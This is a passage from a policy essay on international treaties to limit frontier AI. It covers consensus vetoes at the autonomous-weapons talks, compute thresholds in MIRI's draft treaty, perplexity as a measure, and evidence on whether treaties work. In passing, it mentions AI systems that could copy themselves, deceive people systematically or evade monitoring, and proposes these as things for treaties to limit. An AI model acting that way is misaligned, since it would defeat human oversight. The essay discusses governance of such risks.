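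ICRC (2026) regretted that members had not agreed to a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called the outcome a significant step forward (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The outcome is some progress, since the experts will now write a complete text instead of its elements, and have two years instead of three. But the new mandate, like the old one, leaves the nature of the text open, and after three years under the old mandate the same governments still disagreed about whether to have binding rules.

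### How consensus turns an open question into a veto

Postponing part of a treaty is fairly safe if every government would be worse off without that part, but dangerous if some would be happy never to settle it. The United States and the Soviet Union could leave the inspection article of their draft blank in 1967 because neither wanted a non-proliferation treaty without inspections. On autonomous weapons, the American government says it sees no need for new legal limits, so it loses nothing if the experts fail to recommend a protocol in 2028.

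A question can look technical and still be unsafe to postpone. The rules on when a researcher must register to download a gene sequence are technical, but they determine who gets vaccines. An AI treaty might safely leave for later how often inspectors visit a data centre. It could not safely postpone deciding whether the compute threshold falls above or below the leading American models, even though the threshold is only a number.

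Under a consensus rule, governments that prefer the gap can preserve it by continuing to object, while everyone else has to persuade them. On autonomous weapons, they can object when the experts adopt their report, when the members consider it, and when anyone proposes the text of a protocol. At each stage the majority has a reason to offer concessions, because the talks may stop without agreement. The expert group's mandate was due to run out in 2026, so the majority in Geneva had more to lose by holding firm than Russia did.

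Even mild reluctance can block agreement when so many governments have a veto. If each of the CCW's 128 members were 99 per cent likely to accept a text, and each decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28 per cent. Real governments do not decide independently, and most dislike being the only one to object. This pressure works well on small countries but poorly on Russia or the United States, so in practice the veto mostly empowers strong governments, which need it least.

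The CCW's consensus rule is also stricter than treaty law requires. Russia could have let the other states write a protocol and then declined to join it. Instead, it blocked the mandate, which kept them from using the convention to adopt rules that would bind only themselves.

The case for consensus is still respectable. Japan told the UN in 2024 that rules on autonomous weapons would be effective only if all the relevant countries took part, including those with advanced technology. Consensus has also produced rules before, such as the protocol on blinding lasers. CCW members adopted another protocol in 2003, on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, so Bot Mutiny is slightly too harsh when it reports, citing the Guardian, that the CCW has made no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. But neither protocol threatened anything that the major armies considered essential. Autonomous weapons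 are already in use, and the countries with the strongest armies expect to need them.

### Leaving a blocked forum

When a veto blocks a majority, the majority can negotiate elsewhere. In 1996, CCW members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban, and they signed one in Ottawa fourteen months later. The United States joined the final negotiations and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join the treaty. Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after CCW members failed to agree in 2006 to negotiate a treaty. Governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

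The landmine treaty, with about 160 member states, and the cluster munitions treaty, with about 110, both achieved a good deal without the main powers. Members have destroyed tens of millions of mines, and the trade in them nearly disappeared. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but it destroyed millions of its own mines and hardly used any for decades after the 1991 Gulf War.

Løvold concludes that governments serious about autonomous weapons must now follow this route. An agreed definition would help them, and the October vote suggests that many countries would take part. However, the 163 countries that voted for the resolution may not all ratify a treaty, and they voted for an instrument, which need not be binding.

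The war in Ukraine has shown the limits of a ban that the main powers have not joined. Russia belongs to neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty, and has used both weapons there on a huge scale. Ukraine has used cluster munitions too, some of them supplied by the United States. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because they want to be able to mine their borders against Russia. 日本時事新聞 raises a similar worry for Japan, which could be bound by a protocol on autonomous weapons that China, Russia and North Korea had not joined.

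Moving negotiations to another forum also fails if the new treaty still lets the same country block it. In 1996, India blocked the nuclear test ban in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But India is one of the 44 countries that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, and it has neither signed nor ratified it.

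For AI, the value of a treaty among willing countries depends heavily on the danger it is meant to prevent. Every country that gives up landmines spares some people from injury, whatever its neighbours do, but a single country outside a ban on superintelligence could defeat the ban's purpose. Without the United States and China, willing countries would do better to agree on how to test models, report accidents and decide which AI products to admit to their markets. Such an agreement would give foreign companies at least some reason to be careful.

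## The objection that superintelligence and its limits cannot be defined

Campaigners want to ban superintelligence but have no agreed definition of it. Critics object that a ban needs a line between lawful and unlawful systems, and that nobody can say where it lies. In talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, government experts agreed on a working definition but not on what to forbid.

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 and tens of thousands of people signed. The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for the work and a "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, complained that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. He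 also asked how anyone could show that superintelligence was safe without building it.

The critics have a good case. A company needs to know whether a training run is lawful before starting it, but it can only find out what a model can do by training it. Being better than people at essentially all cognitive tasks is also a poor test of danger. AI's abilities are uneven, so a system that could design its own successors might still fail at something most people find easy, and therefore not meet the definition. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a ban, admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. A low limit on training would forbid many harmless systems, but a high one might not take effect until a dangerous system had already been trained.

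A law can still work if its limit doesn't match the danger exactly. Nobody knows how much alcohol will make a particular driver crash, but governments set a cautious limit that police can measure at the roadside. Some drivers who would have got home safely lose their licences. A cautious limit on AI would mean giving up far more, because it would forbid useful systems, so governments would find it harder to agree on where to set it.

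### Defining a ban by outcome or by input

A ban can define what it forbids by an outcome, such as human extinction, or by inputs and activities, such as the computing power used in training. Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, criticises proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) that define AGI as whatever could lead to extinction, arguing that such a rule could not take effect until the damage was done, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

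This is slightly overstated, because a ban on systems that could cause extinction would apply before any system had done so. But prosecutors would have to prove that a particular system could cause extinction, and the company's lawyers would reply that it had never harmed anyone. Hernandez prefers laws that penalise risky conduct itself. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has broken in. Under American export controls, supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence whatever the supplier intended.

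The blogger TsviBT asked between five and ten people what a ban on AGI might look like and found that none of them had thought about it (*What could a policy banning AGI look like*). TsviBT wondered whether the lack of a definition was much of a problem, since the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time. Hernandez replies that society can survive a court that confuses murder with manslaughter, but might not survive a similar mistake about AGI. Murderers also go to prison, whereas a ban modelled on the EU's AI Act would rely mainly on fines, which companies might treat as a business expense. The Act prohibits selling, deploying and using certain systems, but not building them in-house. Companies might also look for gaps in the rules, as multinationals do with tax.

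Hernandez wants precise limits on an AI's dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help or systematically deceiving people, and cites numbers used in nuclear arms control as models: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These examples are better evidence for starting early than Hernandez suggests, because none of the numbers is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency chose the first two for its inspections after the treaty was in force, and the missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement that exporting countries made in 1987. Governments could ban the spread of nuclear weapons before they had these numbers because everyone already knew what a nuclear weapon was.

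Precise limits do not prevent evasion either. The 1994 American ban on assault weapons listed features such as bayonet mounts, so manufacturers removed a few of them and kept selling very similar rifles. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited warships by weight and gun size. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), several members broke it, some only in spirit and some outright, before Japan gave notice that it would leave.

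Another drawback of basing a ban on a model's abilities is that developers can fully test a model only after training it. By then, Scher and colleagues argue, governments would have to control how people used a dangerous model as well as stop anyone from training another. Finke adds that nobody has yet defined ability limits that a determined developer could not get around. Inputs are only a rough measure of danger, but inspectors can apply limits on them before a training run begins.

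### How MIRI's draft draws the line

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, uses both kinds of definition. It describes superintelligence by outcome, as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. On its own, this would have the weakness that Hernandez describes. But the draft also limits inputs, and presumes that anyone who exceeds those limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to show that a developer had passed the limit, not what its system could do. Some countries similarly presume that anyone caught with more than a certain amount of a drug is selling it.

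| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed techniques |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Running a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only at monitored sites |
| Research that advances superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify | Restricted |

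The draft settles several points that most proposals leave open. It counts fine-tuning as training, along with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It also specifies how to count operations chips perform at different levels of precision. The separate limit for older models would stop companies from evading the treaty by improving models they already had. The draft does not count the computing power a finished model uses when it spends longer on a question, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that developers have begun to get better results this way.

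Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses, included to make the draft more concrete. They leave other details to annexes, including a more precise definition of an AI chip and a full list of chipmaking equipment. A technical body would propose changes to the definitions. If delay would be dangerous, its director could immediately change the compute threshold, the chip limit or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

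Even "AI" is hard to define. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition might cover a spellchecker, but they fear that limiting it to machine learning would encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by other methods. The broad definition probably does little harm in the compute rules, because training a spellchecker doesn't require 10²² FLOP.

The research rules are much harder to define than the compute rules. Inspectors can count operations, but whether a discovery brings superintelligence closer depends on what other people do with it. A method that makes an ordinary chatbot cheaper to train could also help someone train a much more powerful system. The draft makes exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars, but most AI research falls between those applications and work on superintelligence. Researchers who could be prosecuted for an experiment would want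 to know beforehand whether it was allowed.

### Why a fixed number goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold can quickly become lax as training becomes more efficient. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit in MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model as capable as R1 could be trained within the limit after about 15 months.

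Those 15 months ended in spring 2026. If the rate held, a developer could now match R1 with about 5×10²³ FLOP, half the limit.

The threefold estimate comes from models released up to 2023, and newer evidence suggests faster progress but does not provide a reliable replacement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). But improvement on tests of ability did not speed up as much, and part of the improvement may have come from using more compute. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks more efficient use of compute accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

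OpenAI gave a much higher figure in 2025, saying that the cost of a given level of intelligence was falling about 40-fold a year (Particle.news, *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push*). Cost also falls when chips get cheaper, so this figure is a poor guide to how much compute a training run needs. If the compute needed were now falling tenfold a year, to take an illustrative rate, a model with R1's abilities could have been trained within MIRI's limit after about seven months.

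The same arithmetic applies to much stronger models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that many took far less. The Biden administration's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered them. The compute needed to train a model that took exactly 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall a hundredfold to fit under MIRI's limit, which would take just over four years at the threefold rate and two years at the tenfold rate.

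These figures assume that research continues as before, which the research rules in MIRI's draft are meant to prevent. Without such rules, members would have to keep lowering their limits until they could lower them no further. Sixteen H100s would need about five years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute required fell threefold each year, after three years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks. A chip limit lowered at the same rate would by then be less than one H100. Further reductions would extend the limit to ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could or should monitor.

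Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A compute threshold without research rules could delay superintelligence, but it seems unlikely to hold for decades.

### Measuring the model instead of the compute

Governments might avoid some of this by limiting what a model has learned. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a measure called perplexity in shared safety standards. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how uncertain it remains. A perplexity of ten means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options,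 so a lower score is better. Better algorithms and extra chips both lower the score, so a limit on perplexity would not go out of date in the same way as a compute threshold. Developers can also track the score during pretraining and stop when they reach the limit.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls pretraining loss, which is perplexity on another scale, an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model after pretraining. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities, Radar Digital reported. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone would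 encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could bring its own safety risks.

Companies also calculate perplexity on different texts, which makes their scores hard to compare. A treaty could require them all to use the same text, but a developer who obtained it could train a model on it and get a misleadingly good score. A misleadingly bad score would be a bigger problem for a treaty, because a company could stay under the limit by making its model look worse than it was.

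Kaplan would instead combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new models is done by AI. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work. These tests would measure the danger more directly than a count of operations, but governments would have to negotiate several limits instead of one.

### When the ban would end

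The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want a ban to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports it. They do not specify which scientists would have to agree or how to measure public support. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions but leave the details open. These conditions include a years-long record of solving the problem of making AI do what people intend, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under international monitoring.

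Finke looked for precedents in eight treaty regimes, including those on nuclear, biological and missile defence systems, naval forces, climate and ozone. None sets out conditions under which the treaty would have served its purpose and would end. They deal mainly with states that want to leave early. This is understandable for weapons such as anthrax, which nobody expects to become safe. But most people who propose limits on AI expect to lift them one day, so negotiators would have to write such conditions with little precedent.

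Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in order of importance: whether the condition accurately shows that the risk has been dealt with, how much freedom it leaves each state, whether everyone can verify it, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully. The table gives Finke's ratings on the first three.

| Condition for easing the limits | Accuracy | State's freedom | Verifiability |
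|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | High | Not rated |

Progress in safety is the only condition for easing a treaty's limits that has a high rating for accuracy, but researchers do not know how to define it. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had used the first result as its condition would have eased its limits too soon.

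An absence of incidents is easier to check, but it would be weak evidence about more powerful systems that nobody had built yet, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. A council of experts could decide instead, but governments might not accept its judgement if they weighed extinction, unemployment and other risks differently.

Finke therefore recommends setting limits now and agreeing on the conditions for raising them later. States would accept a compute threshold for five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them within five years, they could extend the treaty for two more years or end it. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time it took to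 build the fastest-built large AI data centre so far. The short notice period should let members respond before a country outside the treaty overtook them.

The plan borrows from the ozone convention of 1985, whose members agreed to study the problem and postponed the limits. Finke puts the limits first because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. This would be a good use of delay, since members would learn more about safety while the limits were in place.

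The weak point of Finke's plan is that members would have to agree on an extension, so a government that wanted to end the limits could refuse. Under MIRI's draft, the limits stay in place by default until the council changes them, so either the United States or China could keep them indefinitely with a veto. A government that feared losing control of AI would prefer MIRI's default, and one that expected to win the race would prefer Finke's. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could make the decision, but the members would first have to agree on who belonged to it.

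On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues that AI companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under OpenAI's proposal, companies could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the test for the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably keep track of what a model is doing. This requirement is much narrower than a scientific consensus on safety, and probably easier to test.

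But the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is harsh on a first proposal, but a limit that can rise does not restrain anyone until somebody sets its starting level.

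Altman said the limits could increase "as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). But if people become more capable mainly by using AI, each improvement in AI would help justify a higher limit for the next.

The post is addressed to companies, and Faisal notes that it does not mention a role for governments. Elsewhere, OpenAI has asked governments to establish "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. Governments could use a treaty to set the first limit and decide who checks it, which competing companies may find hard to do among themselves.

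### Which definitions can wait

A description like the one in the Statement is enough to open talks, because delegates only need to know what they are discussing. An exact definition of superintelligence could probably wait indefinitely if the treaty limited inputs, since companies would follow those limits instead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force for more than fifty years without defining "manufacture".

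Before they sign, governments need to know roughly where the compute threshold will be. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop companies from training new models with as much compute as R1 took. At 10²⁶, Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models without changing anything. A government that didn't know which of these it was accepting could hardly explain the treaty to its parliament. It would also need to know who could change the threshold, and whether the limits would lapse if members disagreed.

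An annex can set out the exact number, the rules for counting operations and the list of covered chips, as long as members finish it before the limits take effect. Once members have settled the default, they can take several years longer to agree on the conditions for lifting the limits.

The definition of forbidden research is the hardest to postpone. States could sign a treaty without it, but they could not fairly prosecute anyone for such research until they had written it. Meanwhile, lawful research would keep making the compute threshold less effective, so members would need to finish the definition by the time the threshold took effect, or very soon afterwards.

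## The objection that a vague treaty binds no one

Leaving the compute threshold, the inspection procedures and the definition of superintelligence out of an AI treaty would probably attract more signatures, but critics argue that those signatures would mean very little. They say that governments sign vague treaties because these require nothing of them, and that a weak treaty can take the place of stronger measures. They also expect legislatures to reject the specific rules once someone writes them, because nobody will have told legislators about the burdens beforehand.

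### What high compliance proves

States keep most of their treaties most of the time. In the early 1990s, some scholars, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, concluded from this that international law needs little enforcement. The Chayeses blamed most violations on unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or sudden economic change, and they recommended help and consultation rather than punishment.

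*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) offers a less encouraging explanation for compliance. States choose their treaties, and they may choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. The article compares such states to school orchestras that have had their rehearsals cut by 75 per cent, yet play no more wrong notes than orchestras in a district that kept its rehearsals. A school board member concludes that rehearsing is useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

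Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it makes states depart far from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty can bring larger benefits, but it also gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty, and if either cheats, the other suspends the deal. The threat of a two-round suspension is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent tariff cut, but even the threat of a permanent one cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

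The model assumes that a country that cheats will still care about the other side's response several rounds later. A country that secretly built a superintelligence and could control it might not care. The threat of retaliation could then enforce only an even shallower agreement than in the tariff example, and members would have to rely on catching cheats before they finished building the system.

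The historical cases in the article mostly fit the argument. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, signed in 1979, let the superpowers' nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Mediterranean countries agreed on a plan against pollution by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution got worse. The main exceptions are the treaties around the end of the Cold War that made deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces without any penalties for violations. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system that would have kept those weapons no longer exists. This is fair for the treaties that came into force after it collapsed, but less so for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the Soviet government itself signed and carried out.

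The rules on oil tankers are the most useful case for anyone drafting an AI treaty. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but hardly anyone was watching, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978, governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks instead, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. The new rule regulated equipment instead of behaviour, and governments could stop violators from operating.

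An AI treaty that only required members to keep AI under human control would be shallow by this standard, because every government would say it already did so. Members of the Council of Europe's convention could likewise comply fully without changing anything, since they can meet many of their duties by "maintaining" existing laws.

### When a weak treaty replaces stronger action

Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist who studies environmental negotiations, thinks a shallow treaty often does harm. He uses the term "empty institutions" for bodies that governments set up without the power to make or carry out policy. In the Ecopolitics Podcast, he explains that governments use these bodies to relieve political pressure. When someone demands action, they can answer that they have already established something.

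Forests are one of Dimitrov's examples. Governments failed to agree on a forest convention at the Rio summit in 1992. After eight more years of talks, they created the UN Forum on Forests. Every UN member can attend, but the forum cannot impose obligations on them. Campaigners who wanted a convention then had to explain why the existing forum was not enough.

A weak duty can also lead governments to do only what the treaty requires and delay urgent measures. Villalobos and Maas doubt that it is safe to start with broad, unspecific duties on AI, because harm from AI could come sooner than harm from climate change or be harder to repair.

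Competition makes this more likely for AI than for most subjects. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to treat the minimum as the maximum. Its companies would also have a new argument against stricter national laws, which is that rivals under the same treaty did not have to follow them. In the United States, a company could make that argument against the licences Anthony Aguirre wants.

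Still, a weak treaty can only displace a stronger measure that had some chance of passing. If governments would never have agreed on a forest convention, the forum did the forests little harm. The danger is therefore greatest in a country that is close to adopting strict rules of its own, and smallest in one that would otherwise do nothing. Negotiators can reduce the danger by stating in the treaty that members may go further and by including exact duties wherever they already agree, as in a hybrid convention, though a minister could still cite the treaty as an excuse.

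### Costs that a legislature cannot see

The US Senate approved the climate convention in October 1992, within four months of the Rio summit. Senators could accept it easily because its emissions goal was not binding. But the Senate's foreign relations committee had made clear that any later agreement with binding targets would need another Senate vote.

In July 1997, while governments were negotiating those targets and five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. Under the resolution, the United States should not sign any protocol that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new limits for industrialised countries unless developing countries accepted scheduled limits in the same period. Any such agreement sent to the Senate should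 come with a detailed account of the laws it would require and what it would cost. The resolution was not binding, and Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, but no president submitted it to the Senate.

This history partly supports the critics. The convention's vague terms won the Senate's approval, but not its consent to the specific ones. In 1997, however, senators had a good idea of what the negotiators intended, including the exemption for developing countries, and they objected to that rather than to missing details. Detail can also make a treaty easier to attack. The nuclear test ban came with hundreds of pages of rules, and in 1999 senators voted against it, 51 to 48.

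The Senate has accepted missing details in a treaty when the burden would fall on other countries. It approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 83 votes to 15 in March 1969, two years before the model inspection agreement existed. A ban on superintelligence would oblige the United States to admit inspectors, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not, and would stop some of the country's most valuable companies from building what they have promised investors. Senators would therefore want to know the ban's threshold before they voted.

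If all 100 senators are present, 34 can block a treaty. A president can avoid the two-thirds requirement by using a congressional-executive agreement, which needs a majority in each house of Congress, although opponents in the Senate can often make supporters find 60 votes to end debate. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate this way in 1993 by 61 votes to 38, and would have failed as a treaty. Congress has also approved an arms-control agreement by joint resolution, the 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles. The choice would make little difference to other countries, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as any written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever it is called.

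A president can also make some agreements alone, as Barack Obama did when joining the Paris Agreement. Such an agreement would be a poor basis for banning superintelligence. A company ordered to abandon a training run would probably sue, arguing that the president had no power to forbid it without a law. The next president could also withdraw from the agreement as easily as the last one joined it.

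American courts may also refuse to enforce rules that a treaty's members add later. In 2004, members of the Montreal Protocol decided how much methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying pesticide, the United States could go on using, and on what conditions. An environmental group sued to enforce those conditions. In 2006, a federal appeals court ruled that American courts could not enforce the members' decision because Congress had not made it law. If members of an AI treaty lowered its compute threshold, an American company could therefore ignore the new figure unless Congress had told a regulator to apply it. A treaty that leaves its numbers for later needs a national law that also leaves them open, so Congress would have to agree in advance to limits it had not seen.

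### What researchers have measured

The broadest evidence on whether treaties work is a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which took ten years. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries. They combined the results of the 82 better studies.

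*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. Among these other treaties, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expelling a member. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that a future treaty outside trade and finance is unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement, and may do harm.

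This counts against a convention whose members would mainly exchange reports. But the study is weaker evidence than its conclusion suggests. Countries choose which treaties to join, so the results share the problem that Downs and colleagues found in compliance statistics. States may accept sanctions mostly where they already intend to obey, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. The study associates the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with the most harmful effects, including more child labour. This treaty's effects are also especially hard to test, because nearly every country joined within a few years, leaving almost none for comparison.

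The results on trade are also puzzling. The study associates the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, with less child labour and easier migration, which are among the largest benefits it found. Yet Gowa and Hicks (2018), in *“Big” Treaties, Small Effects*, cite research in which some famous trade agreements, including tariff deals under GATT, did little or nothing to increase trade. If a trade agreement barely affected trade, it probably did not greatly reduce child labour. Some of the measured effect probably reflects the kind of country that joined.

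For AI, the study's biggest limitation is that it left out agreements between two countries, including most American-Soviet arms control, the closest precedent for a deal between the United States and China. An average over human rights and environmental treaties is a reason for caution about a new worldwide convention, but it is weak evidence about a precise agreement between two rivals that watch each other closely.

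The study's findings on timing are more encouraging for people who want an early signature. Effects were largest when measured from the date of signing, much smaller when measured from ratification, and absent when measured from entry into force. Hoffman takes this as evidence that treaties work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal, and that much of this change happens during the negotiations.

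*Before ratification*, a study of when treaties affect national policy, offers another possible explanation. A government that wants a treaty may change its policies early to persuade the other side to ratify. It can adopt measures that benefit the groups whose support that side needs at home. A study that measures a treaty's effects only from ratification misses these changes. For example, China might open some data centres to inspectors before the Senate voted on an AI treaty, to win over doubtful senators. But it would do this only if it valued the treaty, and it would need to know what the senators wanted to see.

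### What a signature obliges a state to do

Supporters of early signature reply that even general promises have legal force. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but its officials have generally accepted that much of it, including this rule, reflects customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

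Article 18 mainly prevents a signatory from making the treaty pointless before it takes effect. It does not oblige the signatory to follow the treaty's rules early. If two countries agreed to return stolen paintings, for instance, neither could burn them while waiting for its parliament to vote. Building a superintelligence after signing a ban on it would be similar, because ratifying the ban later could not undo the act. A training run slightly above the threshold probably would not breach Article 18, since the developer could still delete the model.

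States have sometimes gone further and kept to treaties that were not in force. The United States never ratified the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, but both superpowers broadly kept to its limits until the Reagan administration deliberately exceeded them in 1986. In the 25 years after the nuclear test ban treaty opened for signature, the only countries known to have tested a bomb were India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which had signed it. Legal duty was only one reason for this restraint. The leading nuclear powers had already tested enough to trust their weapons, and they knew that a new test would encourage other countries to test.

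Both treaties had exact terms, so everyone could tell which actions would defeat their purpose. Article 18 would restrict signatories much less if the treaty were vague. If the declared purpose were to keep AI under human control, a signatory could build almost anything and say that people were still in charge of it. A treaty that named superintelligence, even without defining it exactly, would restrict signatories more effectively in an extreme case.

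A signatory can also leave easily. In May 2002, the Bush administration sent the UN a short letter saying that the United States did not intend to join the International Criminal Court, whose treaty the Clinton administration had signed sixteen months earlier. The Bush administration held that this ended any obligation arising from the signature. The reply based on Article 18 is therefore correct but modest, because a signature can forbid a flagrant act only while the government chooses to remain a signatory.

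### What a promise to negotiate is worth

A framework convention usually contains or implies a promise to negotiate the missing rules. The most famous example is Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which members agree to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The non-nuclear states wanted specific steps, such as a ban on testing, but the superpowers would accept only a general duty with no deadline.

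In December 1994, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for its opinion on whether international law ever permits the use of nuclear weapons. In July 1996, the judges divided on that question but agreed unanimously that Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty creates a duty to pursue negotiations on complete nuclear disarmament in good faith and to bring them to a conclusion. The court had explained in a 1969 case on the North Sea that negotiations must be meaningful, which they are not if one side insists on its own position without considering any change to it. By that standard, a government that attended every meeting and rejected every draft could be breaking the law.

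The opinion was advisory, so it bound nobody, and some American officials have argued that it went beyond the treaty's wording. In 2014, the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, sought a binding judgment by suing all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in a way that let the cases against them proceed. In October 2016, the court dismissed all three cases, finding that the Marshall Islands had not been in a legal dispute with those countries before it sued. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court never ruled on whether any country had broken Article VI.

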